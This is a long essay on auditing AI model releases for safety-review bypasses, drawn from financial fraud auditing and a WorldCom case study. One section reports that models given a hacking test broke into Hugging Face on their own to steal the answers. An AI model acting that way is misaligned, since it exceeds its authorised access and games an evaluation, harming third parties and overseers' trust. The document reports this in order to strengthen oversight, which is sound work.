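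Unlike accounting fraud, a bypass does not require intent, because people can skip a required step by forgetting it. An auditor of releases can therefore first establish that a bypass occurred and leave the question of motive to a later investigator.

Many auditors outside the United States follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which more than 130 jurisdictions use. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Auditors must treat management override as a fraud risk, however they assess that risk themselves. The revision mostly tightens the requirements for the work that follows from this presumption. The IAASB's fact sheet, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), lists a new requirement to design procedures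 that do not favour evidence supporting management's claims, and another to judge before the audit ends whether the evidence is sufficient. Auditors must also learn how the company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one.

Because the revised standard bans favouring supportive evidence, an auditor who follows it when checking a launch would look for the signed safety report and also for anything that might contradict it, such as a test run that ended after the signature. Most people would naturally stop once they found the report.

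American standards are moving in the same direction, but more slowly. The AICPA's standards board approved a comparable revision on 20 August 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*). It takes effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028. The PCAOB is still considering whether to revise AS 2401.

### Journal entries become release records

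A journal entry records a transaction in a company's books. It gives the accounts, amount and date, and usually a short explanation. False financial statements often depend on false entries, as at WorldCom, the telecoms company whose internal auditors uncovered a huge fraud in 2002. Under AS 2401, the auditor learns how entries are normally made and who may approve them, selects some to test, and decides which part of the year to focus on. The auditor also asks the staff who process entries whether they have seen anything inappropriate or unusual.

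At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is the release record, which consists of the ticket, approvals and settings change that together give a new group of people access to a model. The release engineers are the people to ask, because an engineer is likely to remember a vice-president telling them to mark a missing report as received.

The PCAOB lists features that fraudulent entries often share, and most of them have a plausible counterpart in releases.

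| Warning sign in the accounts | Counterpart in a release record | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who rarely makes entries made this one | The approver does not normally approve launches of this kind | The usual approver was on leave and had named a deputy |
| The entry dates from the end of the period or later and has little or no explanation | The sign-off came late at night or on deadline day, and the rationale is missing or reads "as discussed" | The approver was in another time zone, and the reasons are in a linked memo |
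| The entry uses an unrelated or seldom-used account | The launch went through a seldom-used route, such as the one for emergency fixes | It was an emergency fix |
| The entry has no account number | The record does not identify the checkpoint | An older form had no field for it |
| The amounts are round or always end in the same digit | Several launches have identical test scores or the same pasted rationale | The launches used the same checkpoint |

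None of these signs proves a bypass. AS 2401 makes the same allowance for financial accounts, because companies sometimes lose documents or make mistakes innocently. The auditor should check how common each sign is across all launches before giving it any weight. If a company approves most of its models on deadline day, a deadline-day approval is weak evidence of a bypass. It is more suspicious when an unusual approver signs on deadline day and gives no reasons, because haste does not explain why the usual approver was missing.

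Software can supply better evidence than the approval form. The PCAOB mentions accounting systems that report failed attempts to record entries and entries recorded outside the normal limits. A release system can keep a similar log. Suppose it blocks a launch at 16:00 because there is no safety report, then allows the same launch at 16:20. Twenty minutes is too short to write a safety report, but the report may already have existed and someone may have forgotten to attach it. The auditor should therefore open the report and check when it was finished. *Audit Focus* (2025), a PCAOB staff note on journal entries, likewise directs auditors to examine the supporting evidence, not just ask about it.

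The same note warns that managers can override automated processes as well as manual ones. This warning matters more for AI developers than for most companies. For example, a script might decide which model updates are small enough to release without a safety review. If a manager has an engineer raise the limit, every later update below the new limit goes out with a clean record, and no individual approval looks odd. The auditor therefore has to test changes to the release software as well as the releases.

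Accountants can also alter the figures in draft financial statements without making a journal entry. Similarly, an engineer can add a customer to the list of people with access without opening a release ticket. An auditor who reviews only the tickets will miss that launch.

### How many launches to test

Before choosing which launches to test, the auditor needs a complete list of them. The revised ISA 240 requires evidence that the list of journal entries is complete. PCAOB staff report that auditors of smaller public companies often fail to check completeness, and that some also fail to test entries that met their own criteria for suspicion. For releases, the auditor can build a second list from access logs, billing data and public announcements, and compare it with the company's list. The auditor needs to investigate any launch that appears only in the second list first, because whoever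 launched it left it out of the release records.

Suppose the invented developer's list passes this check. It has 60 launches, of which 3 are unrecorded bypasses, though the auditor does not know that yet. The auditor picks 25 at random, which seems a generous sample, and leaves 35 untested. The chance that one particular bypass falls among the untested launches is 35/60. Given that it does, the chance for another is 34/59, and for the last 33/58. The chance of missing all three is therefore

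(35 × 34 × 33) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 39,270 / 205,320 ≈ 19%.

Almost one audit in five would report no bypasses at a company that had three. The auditor must test 38 launches to have at least a 95% chance of catching one or more, since a sample of 37 has a 5.2% chance of missing all three.

Catching one bypass is a modest aim, though, when the board will want to know about every one.

| Launches tested | Chance of missing all three bypasses | Chance of finding all three |
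|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19% | 7% |
| 38 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 59 | 0% | 95% |
| 60 | 0% | 100% |

The row for 59 can be checked without the formula. If the auditor tests 59 of the 60 launches, the chance that the one left out is a bypass is 3 in 60, or 5%. A 95% chance of finding all three bypasses therefore requires testing 59 launches, so the auditor may as well test all 60.

Financial auditors can seldom test everything, because a large company makes far too many journal entries to examine each one. They also mainly want to know whether the accounts as a whole are materially wrong. In an audit of releases, a single bypass may matter, and testing all 60 files instead of 38 is manageable. A developer that releases hundreds of small updates would need software to do the basic checks, and that software would need oversight too. Gomez and colleagues describe such continuous auditing as demanding to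 set up but little burden on the teams under audit, since the auditors no longer have to keep asking them for records.

After testing every launch for the basic facts, the auditor should examine some more closely, with interviews and a full reading of the test logs. These should include launches with warning signs and a few unremarkable ones picked at random, because an executive who knows the signs can avoid them. ISA 240 requires an element of unpredictability in the choice of procedures for this sort of reason.

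### Estimates become risk ratings

Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates. A company that sells on credit, for example, must estimate how much its customers will fail to pay, and a manager who wants to report a higher profit can choose a lower estimate. That estimate may be defensible in any one year, but if it turns out too low every year, the auditor has reason to suspect bias.

Under AS 2401, the auditor judges how far to trust this year's figures by comparing the previous year's estimates with what happened, concentrating on those where fraud is a risk. The PCAOB specifies that this review should not reopen the auditor's own earlier judgements, which were based on what was known at the time. If the auditor finds signs of bias, ISA 240 requires them to re-evaluate the estimates together, because several small biases in the same direction can add up.

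Risk ratings in a safety review are the equivalent of accounting estimates. The auditor lists each rating with its date, author and evidence, and later adds what outside tests, users or incidents have shown the model can do. The hypothetical developer's chief executive released a model in June against the advisory group's recommendation, arguing that further hacking tests would add nothing. By December there should be some evidence of whether that was right. If users have found hacking abilities well beyond the rating, the June decision is still a valid overrule, but the auditor has learned something about the chief executive's judgement and should read the next such memo more sceptically.

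Even scrupulous reviewers will tend to give safety ratings that later prove too low, because new tools and prompts can reveal abilities they missed, while hardly anything reveals that a model is less capable than it seemed. This makes a look-back at safety ratings harder to interpret than one at unpaid bills, which mostly lacks this problem. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance that five wrong ratings would all be too low would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Because they are not equally likely, five such errors are weaker evidence of deliberate bias than that figure suggests.

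Comparing groups of ratings is more informative. Bias would tend to produce more rating errors for launches with a publicly announced date than for those without one, and more ratings just below a threshold that would have triggered expensive safeguards. With only 60 launches a year, the groups will be small, so a difference between them proves little by itself but is a reason to interview the reviewers.

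In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, for its forthcoming Astra model. On 1 September, after further tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level. A look-back should count the August judgement in the reviewers' favour, because a list of only their mistakes cannot show how often they were right.

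GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to score. OpenAI rated it High, one level lower, and in July it was among the models that broke into Hugging Face. To judge whether the break-in refutes the rating, an auditor would have to work out what Sol did without help from the other models, and whether it relied on an ability that the rating had excluded.

### Unusual transactions become launches in an unusual form

AS 2401 directs auditors to examine significant transactions that fall outside normal business, or whose timing, size or nature is unusual. Companies sometimes have good reasons for such deals. The auditor reads the documents, checks whether the managers' explanation fits them, finds out whether the right people approved the deal, and asks what business purpose it served. Warning signs include a deal signed shortly before the end of the financial period and undone shortly afterwards, a deal that let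 the company reach a financial target, and managers who care more about how the deal will appear in the accounts than about the deal itself.

This last sign applies especially well to releases. If, in messages before a launch, staff discuss at length whether it counts as a "release" and hardly mention what the company hopes to learn from it, the company may well have chosen the form of the launch to avoid the review.

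Releases labeled "experimental" are the most familiar case, and Google's use of the label for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a well-known example. An experiment ordinarily has a question to answer, a limited group of participants and an end date. The auditor can ask for all three and check whether access ended on that date or became general availability without a new decision.

The auditor would ask similar questions about the purpose of partner tests. Suppose one of the invented developer's launches is a "partner test" at a bank. The agreement sets no test tasks, requires no report of the results and runs for a year, and the bank's entire staff have access. The auditor would treat this as a launch to a customer. The label did no harm if the company still carried out the review that such launches require, so the auditor would look for that review.

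Wide use by the developer's own staff may be the easiest of these launches to miss, because it involves no announcement or customer. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, that models used inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan also suspects that published evaluations do not represent how the models have been used. Chan made these remarks at a press briefing and did not tie the lack of testing to a specific incident, but they support counting internal use as a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's internal deployment, which auditors can compare with the access logs.

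### The July 2026 dispute over an internal OpenAI model

The most serious public dispute about internal use concerned the other model in the Hugging Face break-in, which was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) described that model as an internal research prototype the company had never intended to release, in a statement first published on 21 July and updated a week later. Several AI policy specialists told Nolan that the model seemed to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

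Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end. OpenAI commits in the framework to halting further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

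Nathan Calvin of Encode thought that the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model, and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought so too on a plain reading, since it had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he also thought OpenAI could dispute this, because it was unclear whether the flaws covered "all severity levels", and OpenAI might hold that a model must first show it can take control of the core of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

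The critics have the better case on the description of a new attack. OpenAI had set its models a difficult hacking test, and they decided for themselves to break into another company, Hugging Face, and steal the answers. It is debatable whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target and whether a test task counts as a high-level goal. The description of flaws in "many" critical systems is harder to satisfy with one incident. The framework is also difficult to apply here because it rates models individually, and OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of models. The prototype was running with its refusals of hacking requests reduced, but this doesn't weaken the critics' case, because the threshold concerns what a model is able to do, regardless of what it refuses.

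OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It promised a technical report and, once its investigation was complete, a review with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It also deactivated the prototype. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. The prototype therefore had not been designated Critical earlier, but OpenAI may have assessed it and found it below the Critical threshold.

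An auditor inside the company could settle whether the prototype was launched without the required review by asking for its rating, the date of the rating and the list of people who had access at that time. OpenAI would have needed a rating even though it never meant to release the model, because its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development "irrespective of deployment plans". If hundreds of staff were using the prototype before anyone had rated it, the auditor should report a launch without the required review. If only a few researchers were testing it, that may not count as a launch, but the company would still have needed a rating to know whether it had to stop development.

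The safeguards are separate from the rating. OpenAI later acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied the safeguards on its released models to all its internal evaluations.

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. It had also paused two weeks of training on models meant for deployment, and its largest planned training run was on hold. Much of the framework dated from 2023, so there were good reasons to revise it, but the July wording still applies to the July prototype.

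### Control tests for AI developers

Gomez and colleagues propose tests specifically for frontier developers, but offer them as illustrations, not as methods already tried at such a company.

One procedure is to read the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee for launches that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. This would find the invented developer's June launch if the minutes mention the advisory group's objection. Such a launch may well be a proper overrule, so the auditor still has to ask the six questions about it. Because a secretary can leave an objection out of the minutes, the auditor should also read the advisory group's reports.

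The paper also suggests looking for launches that the safety framework stopped or materially changed, which would be evidence that the reviews have some influence. Another test compares the company's decisions with its stated numerical limits on risk. This is the easiest test to apply where such limits exist, but it is of little use when a company relies on a "holistic judgment", as OpenAI does.

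The auditor can check whether the company released the model it tested by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two versions, which match only if the files are identical. If they differ because training continued after the tests, the auditor looks for the note explaining why the company did not reassess the model. Gomez and colleagues would also have auditors search the history of the training code for changes that nobody authorised or documented. If human testers made the model misbehave, the auditors would check that the company fixed the underlying weakness instead of only blocking the prompts the testers had used.

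Some of these tests require more evidence than minutes and policies. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident procedures but still left known security flaws unrepaired before its 2017 data breach. They advise auditors to offer only limited assurance, a weaker form of conclusion, if a developer refuses to provide its logs, and to explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

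### Where the analogy fails

Financial auditors have an advantage over auditors of releases because companies keep their accounts by double entry, recording each transaction in at least two places so that the totals balance. A manager who invents a million dollars of sales must also invent a matching entry, usually money that customers owe. That second entry gives the auditor a separate chance of finding the fraud, because the customers never pay and, if the auditor writes to them, will say they never bought anything.

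Release records do not balance in this way, so someone can delete a failed safety test and the remaining records will still agree. The best substitute is to compare systems that record the same event for different purposes. The computers that ran the deleted test may have logged the time they spent on it, and the team that pays for computing may have a bill. But no bookkeeping rule ensures that these traces exist, and an administrator with wide access might erase several of them at once. An auditor should therefore find out early which logs the company's senior managers can alter, either directly or through others.

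Risk ratings also lack an agreed measure. An estimate of unpaid bills can eventually be checked against an actual sum, on which two accountants will usually agree. A rating of High for hacking has no unit. Later evidence can show that the rating was too low, but a year without incidents does not show that it was right, because the model may have had a dangerous ability that nobody used. Accountants work from common rules, whereas each developer defines its own risk levels, so an auditor cannot readily compare one company's record of ratings with another's.

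Reviewers could reduce this problem by attaching a prediction to each rating. For a model rated below the Critical level, they might predict that it will not break into a specified test network without human help, even with the best tools available six months later. An auditor could run the test at that point and record whether the reviewers were right.

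## How WorldCom's internal auditors found the override

Double-entry bookkeeping did not prevent the fraud at WorldCom, because for every dollar accountants took out of expenses, they added a dollar somewhere else, and the books still balanced. The fullest account of how internal auditors found the entries is *Report of Investigation* (2003), by Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, who joined WorldCom's board after the scandal broke. They could not interview the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, his controller, David Myers, or anyone at the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, so they know more about what these people did than why they did it.

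WorldCom paid other companies to carry its customers' calls, and these "line costs" should have reduced its profit as they arose. WorldCom booked some of them as investments, which pushed the cost into later years and turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million in the second quarter of 2001 into a reported profit of $159 million.

Sullivan had accountants record operating costs as investments in five successive quarters, starting with the first quarter of 2001, for a total of about $3.5 billion. This was a plain case of management override, because WorldCom's policy prohibited the practice and the amounts never went through the usual procedure for approving investments.

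### From a complaint to the ledger

In March 2002 an executive in the wireless division complained to Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit. According to Time's *Cynthia Cooper*, he told her that corporate accounting had taken $400 million from his reserve and used it to raise WorldCom's income. Beresford and colleagues put the sum at $168 million over six quarters. The reserve, an allowance for bills that customers would never pay, had fallen below zero by the end of December 2001, as if the division expected to collect more than it had billed.

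Cooper asked Andersen, the audit firm, about the company's reserves. Andersen assured her that they were adequate for the company as a whole, and Sullivan told her the same. When she kept asking, Sullivan shouted at her. "When someone is hostile, my instinct is to find out why," she told Time. Her team began redoing part of Andersen's work, late at night and in secret, and one member copied data to CDs in case somebody destroyed the originals.

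The complaint mattered because it gave Cooper a reason to doubt two sources she would normally have relied on, though it had nothing to do with line costs. In late May she brought forward an audit of capital spending, the money a company invests in lasting assets. Beresford and colleagues heard conflicting explanations for why she moved the audit, including a letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, and an article about WorldCom's accounting for labour. The quarrel over the reserve probably contributed, but nobody has established that it was the cause.

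Internal audit had nearly found the override in December 2001, during an earlier audit of capital spending. It received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of nine months' spending to "Corporate". This was about a third of the company's total, and not far below the $2.9 billion spent by the department that ran the entire network. Glyn Smith, a manager in internal audit, asked by e-mail what projects made up the bulk of it, "just so I'll have an answer if the question is asked". Beresford and colleagues could not find out what answer he got. The final audit report listed $174 million for Corporate, with a footnote that the figure excluded line costs, among other things. The auditors were studying operations, so they did not ask for the documents behind the $2.3 billion.

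On 29 May 2002 the auditors asked Sanjeev Sethi, who reported on capital spending, why several internal reports of that spending disagreed. Sethi attributed part of the difference to "prepaid capacity", which was about $800 million a quarter, but said he did not understand it and referred them to Myers. The same day, Mark Abide, whose group kept the list of WorldCom's assets, told them he had booked prepaid capacity but was not sure what it was. Both men knew much more than they said, and neither offered the schedules their groups used to track the entries, but the auditors now had a term to search for.

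Gene Morse, another manager in internal audit, searched the computerised journal entries. Once he had access, he quickly found the one for the first quarter of 2002 because it was very large and in round dollars. The Wall Street Journal (2002) described a more laborious search through hundreds of thousands of entries, and Cooper told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that her team's queries had started to crash the system. These accounts are compatible because an entry that is hard to reach can still be easy to recognise. An operations manager who had been given full access that May for another project found the entries in about ten minutes.

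### Two weeks in June

Myers tried to discourage the audit. On 4 June he asked Cooper by e-mail what there was to examine, "since we are spending nothing, in relative terms". On 11 June Sullivan told her that prepaid capacity consisted of line costs WorldCom had booked as assets. He asked her to wait until the third quarter and then audit only the second quarter's figures, because management had some things to "clean up" first. He planned to write off the false assets in a restructuring, alongside many billions of dollars of other charges.

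Cooper carried on, and the next day she recorded the conversation in a memo. WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act* (2002), dated 8 July, cites her memo and includes the request for a delay, which was missing from the company's *Sworn Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act* (2002), dated 30 June. According to the memo, Sullivan also said that the transfers began in the third quarter of 2001. On 20 June he told directors that the transfers might have begun in the first quarter, and a day later he confirmed that they had.

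On 12 June Cooper and Smith contacted Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee. At his request they also spoke to Farrell Malone, a partner at KPMG, which had replaced Andersen on 16 May. When the group met on 13 June, Cooper wanted to inform the whole committee. Bobbitt and Malone thought it premature to raise the matter at the next day's meeting, because the audit was unfinished and nobody had yet obtained any documents or calculations to justify the entries. On 14 June Sullivan told the board to expect a complicated second quarter.

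On Monday 17 June, the auditors went looking for support for the entries. They first asked Betty Vinson, an accountant who had made some of them. She said she did not know what the entry was for, but that Myers or her superior, Buddy Yates, would have support. The auditors walked straight to Yates's office. He said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was and sent them to Myers, who said he had no support and was not going to create any. Myers said he had been uncomfortable with the entries, but they were difficult to stop once they had started. Going from one office to the next probably helped, because it left the three little time to agree on a story.

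Myers told Malone much the same on 18 June. The next day Malone met Sullivan, who explained why the business had needed the extra capacity but produced no documents to support the accounting. When Myers said he would have to create some, Malone replied that he was not interested in fabricated support. On 20 June Sullivan asked Bobbitt for the rest of the week before the matter went to the audit committee. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day.

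Some of the non-accountants at the meeting found Sullivan's reasoning plausible, and the committee gave him until Monday to set it out in writing. He wrote two pages that argued the business case but didn't calculate the sums. On 24 June both KPMG and Andersen told the committee that the entries broke accounting rules. The next day, less than four weeks after the internal auditors first heard of prepaid capacity, the board dismissed Sullivan, Myers resigned, and WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion out of expenses.

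The company filed for bankruptcy in July. By March 2003 Beresford and colleagues had counted $9.25 billion of improper entries going back to 1999, including inflated revenue and the misuse of other reserves. The Jackson Free Press gives a later figure of $11 billion. Cooper's team had found well under half of the total, so an auditor who confirms one bypass should not assume it is the only one.

### What had protected the entries

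Internal audit answered to Sullivan in most respects. Accountants who disliked the entries told Beresford and colleagues that they had nowhere to complain, because their own managers were making or requesting the entries and internal audit reported to Sullivan, who was behind them. Until 2002 the unit mostly kept to operational matters to avoid duplicating Andersen's work and, one employee said, to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard". It was also short of staff, with one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecoms companies.

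Andersen had a different problem, for which it was partly to blame. Myers and his colleagues repeatedly refused to let it see the computerised general ledger, where most of the improper entries were easy to spot. Under existing auditing standards, such refusals were a possible sign of fraud, but Andersen appears never to have told the audit committee about them. In July 2001 Myers also had the employee in charge of system security keep the internal auditors out of the area that showed corporate adjustments.

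Andersen also let management see what it planned to test. On 16 August 2001 Myers and Abide received its plan to examine assets under construction, the account that held the first two quarters' false entries. Six days later Abide moved $544 million out of that account and recorded it as ten finished assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Beresford and colleagues infer from the timing that the transfers were meant to hide the money from Andersen. This kind of evasion is harder when management can't predict what auditors will test.

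To make the false entries, staff only had to follow instructions. The general accounting department often booked hundreds of millions of dollars based on an e-mail or a Post-it note, so a false instruction looked like any other. By January 2002 some people had begun to refuse. In April one of the department's directors would not ask his staff to make the latest entry, and Abide would not let his group make it. Two weeks later Vinson booked the full $818 million. The refusals did not stop the fraud, because Myers and Yates could always ask someone else, and nobody who refused went to internal audit. At an AI developer, the auditor should therefore ask the release engineers whether anyone has refused to open access to a model, as well as who eventually opened it.

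### What carries over to model releases

Auditors who review releases should be able to read the access, settings and test logs without asking the executives they are auditing. Their permission must also cover changes made by senior staff, which WorldCom's controller refused to let auditors examine. If someone refuses access, the auditor should report the refusal to the board as a finding. Cooper's team had to work at night and save its own copies of the records. A developer can make this unnecessary by keeping a second copy of the logs that managers cannot alter.

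Cooper and Malone also got further by asking for supporting documents than they would have by asking for explanations. Sullivan could explain persuasively why WorldCom should treat its costs as investments, but he had no answer when asked for the calculations. Suppose an auditor asks about one of the invented developer's three unrecorded bypasses. The engineer says a product manager confirmed the review was complete, the product manager says a vice-president had the report, and the vice-president says the model hardly differs from the previous one. All of this may be true, but if nobody can produce a safety report, an exception or a note dated before the launch, the launch still counts as a bypass, though not necessarily a deliberate one. Missing papers can also mean poor filing. At WorldCom, investigators found some of the accounting records spilling out of boxes in a storage room.

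Cooper could call Bobbitt, the audit committee chair, without anyone's permission. At a company where the chief executive approves releases, staff need similar access to a director who is not an executive. Cooper told CFO magazine that internal audit should report to the audit committee on everything, because finance chiefs still set the pay of many heads of internal audit. Conditions were unusually good when she called Bobbitt. The domineering chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had resigned in April, and KPMG, the new external auditor, had no earlier opinion to defend. Most directors had been reluctant to challenge management under Ebbers, so the same call a year earlier might have achieved less.

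The case differs from model releases in other ways. Morse could recognise the entries by their size, whereas an engineer can release a dangerous model with the same small settings change as a harmless one. That is another reason to check every launch instead of looking for conspicuous ones. WorldCom's auditors could also appeal to accounting rules that the company had not written. Even Andersen, which had approved the 2001 accounts, agreed that the entries broke those rules. An AI developer writes its own framework and can dispute what the framework means, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

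WorldCom could restate its accounts, although this did not give investors their money back. A developer can withdraw a model from its servers but cannot undo what people have already done with it. Bobbitt and Malone had a reasonable case for waiting a few days for supporting evidence, since the accounts were already published. The case is much weaker when people are using a model that may have been released without its tests. In that situation, the auditor should immediately tell a director that the evidence of a review is missing, and keep looking for it.

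## Comparing release dates with review and approval dates

Several computer systems record dates for a model launch, and after a proper review those dates fall in a fixed order. An auditor can check the order for a whole year's launches without knowing much about AI, mostly by subtracting dates. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between how a control is designed and how it operates in practice. Comparing dates tests how it operates, since a well-written rule that every launch needs approval still fails if the approvals arrive late.

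### Seven dates for each launch

The auditor looks up seven dates for every launch on the complete list. People can overwrite several of them, so each needs a second source.

| Date | Main source | How easily someone could change it | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint fixed | Model registry, the company's catalogue of saved versions | Fairly easily: copying a file can reset its date, and staff can move a label to another file | Training logs |
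| Testers given access | Access-control log | Only an administrator could | Testers' invitations and first test run |
| Results due | Testers' contract or instructions | Easily, if the deadline is a field in a ticket | Testers' own copy |
| Report finished | Document system | Anyone can type a date on the cover, but few can alter the version history | E-mail that delivered the report |
| Approval signed | Approval ticket or electronic signature service | The typed date easily, the system's time stamp with difficulty | Message telling the release engineer to go ahead |
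| First outside access | Log of requests to the model | Only an administrator could | Billing records and customers' own logs |
| System card published | Website's publishing system | The web team can change the date shown on the page | Outside captures of the page |

The date of first outside access needs the most care because it serves as the release date in the calculations. This is when someone in the new group could first use the model, which may be days before the announcement. For an internal launch, the auditor uses the date when staff outside the team that built and tested the model first used it.

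If two sources give different dates, the auditor notes both and calculates with the one from the source that the people running the launch could not alter. Auditors should collect the dates soon after each launch, because companies delete old logs. In a hypothetical audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company had purged key data under its ordinary retention rules before anyone investigated.

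Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice should already have documented some of this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most capable models, requires a Model Report to describe the resources that testers received, including time. Each update to the report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

### Four tests

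| Test | Formula | Result that flags the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Approval lag | Release date − approval date | Below zero (approval after the fact), or no approval date at all |
| Testing window | Working days from testers' first access to their deadline, counting both days | Fewer than the required minimum |
| Documentation lag | System card date − release date | More than the rules allow |
| Checkpoint match | Hash of tested checkpoint = hash of released checkpoint | The two differ |

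One of the invented developer's launches illustrates the first two formulas. The developer's rules require a testing window of 10 working days. Testers had the model from Tuesday 3 March to Monday 9 March 2026. The developer released it on Tuesday 10 March, and an executive approved the release on Thursday 12 March.

Approval lag = 10 March − 12 March = −2 days

Testing window = 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 March = 5 working days

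The launch fails both tests. Waiting two days for the signature would have fixed the late approval but not the short testing period, because the tenth working day of testing was 16 March. Even if the reviewers had needed no time to write a report, the release would still have been about a week too early.

The same developer's June launch passes. If testers got access when the company froze the checkpoint on 1 June, they had 10 working days by 12 June. The chief executive approved the launch on 18 June and the company released the model on 22 June, so the approval lag is 4 days. The system card also came out on 22 June, so the documentation lag is zero.

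A very long gap between approval and release is also worth checking, because an approval signed three months before a release may cover an earlier version of the model.

The auditor judges the testing window against the developer's own rules, because a launch that met them was not a bypass. The European Commission provides a second benchmark, with at least 20 business days as its example of a period that suits most risks and test methods. The March and June launches both had shorter windows. Since the figure is an example and not a fixed minimum, the auditor should ask a signatory to explain a shorter window before calling it a breach.

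California allows no delay between a new frontier model's release and its documentation, while the EU allows the short delays described earlier. A signatory that updates a Model Report must give the updated report to the regulator within five business days of confirming the update. The invented developer published every required system card on time, so this test adds no flags.

The seven dates should also fall in the order the table lists them. If the developer fixed the final checkpoint after testing began, the testers were working on an earlier version. If the executive signed before the reviewers finished their report, the executive approved something other than the finished report, perhaps a draft or a verbal summary. EU launches add another date to this order, because signatories must confirm their safety framework at least two weeks before they place a model on the market.

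### Matching the tested checkpoint to the released one

Even if the dates are in the right order, the company may have kept training the model after the tests and released a later checkpoint under the same name. The auditor checks for this by comparing hashes of the two versions. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The testers hash the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and put the result in their report. The auditor then watches an engineer hash the weights on the servers that customers use.

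Checking a model's name is no substitute for checking a hash of its weights. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, applied a hash check to every public checkpoint it used. The check failed for Pythia-2.8B, part of a widely used family of research models, because files labelled as one version held exact copies of another version's weights. The files loaded normally and had plausible sizes, so simpler checks would have missed the mistake. If an error like this can survive in files that many researchers download, it can probably survive in a company's internal files, where fewer people check them.

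Software can make the comparison automatically. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on computers in many places. Each computer that generated text for the training downloaded new checkpoints in pieces, reassembled them, and compared each checkpoint's SHA-256 hash with a reference from the computers that had produced it. It discarded any checkpoint that did not match. A release system could likewise block weights whose hash does not appear in an approved safety report, although an administrator might still be able to switch the check off.

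The reference hash must be stored where the release team cannot edit it, or someone could replace it along with the file. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that developers commit to hashes of their training records during training, so that later tampering produces a mismatch. Testers could do something similar by sending the checkpoint's hash to internal audit on the first day of testing.

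The hashes can differ even when the company released essentially the same model, because any change to the weights, however small, changes the hash (*Training Leaves Traces*, 2026). For example, developers often convert weights to a more compact number format before release. The auditor should then ask for the conversion log and the hashes from before and after the conversion. If there is no log, the statistical signatures that *Training Leaves Traces* finds in weights could help show whether one checkpoint descends from another. Even a descendant of a tested checkpoint needs its own tests, because further training can add dangerous abilities.

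A matching hash has limits too, because a model file can stay identical while the software around it changes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that stores the hash with a list of software versions and checks both before loading the model. Dhekne tested it on files of up to one gibibyte, far smaller than a frontier model.

For frontier models, the more serious changes are likely to involve the tools the model can use, the filters on its answers and the computing power it can use for each answer, none of which alters the weights. The European Commission lists extra tools and extra computing power among the changes that can undermine an earlier risk assessment. If a developer deliberately makes a change that undermines the earlier assessment, it must complete a new full assessment before release. The auditor should therefore compare the settings used in testing with those at release,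 as well as comparing the hashes.

### Sorting the flags

The auditor runs the tests on all 60 of the fictional developer's launches, and 9 fail at least one test. The table counts each of those 9 once, under its most serious failure.

| Gravest failure | Launches | Reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 2 | Nobody with authority made a decision |
| Approval after release | 4 | Someone decided, but people were already using the model |
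| Different checkpoint | 2 | Someone decided in time, but on evidence about another version |
| Short testing window | 1 | Someone decided in time about the right model, but on thin evidence |

The March launch is listed under "approval after release", although its testing window was also too short. Counting every failure separately would bring the total above nine, and the board might think more launches were affected than actually were. The auditor should still keep a record of the lesser failures, because a manager who fixes the approval process may leave the testing schedule unchanged.

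This ranking makes counting easier but doesn't measure danger. A different checkpoint with a new hacking ability is more dangerous than a harmless update that someone approved an hour late. A flagged launch is also not necessarily a bypass. Of the nine flagged launches, five have an entry in the exception register and one was flagged because of a data error, which leaves three unrecorded bypasses.

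An auditor who finds several flags in one team does not have to wait for the next scheduled audit. Gomez and colleagues list deployments without the required safety sign-off as a reason for an unscheduled review, which can reach a limited conclusion in six to eight weeks.

### How people falsify dates

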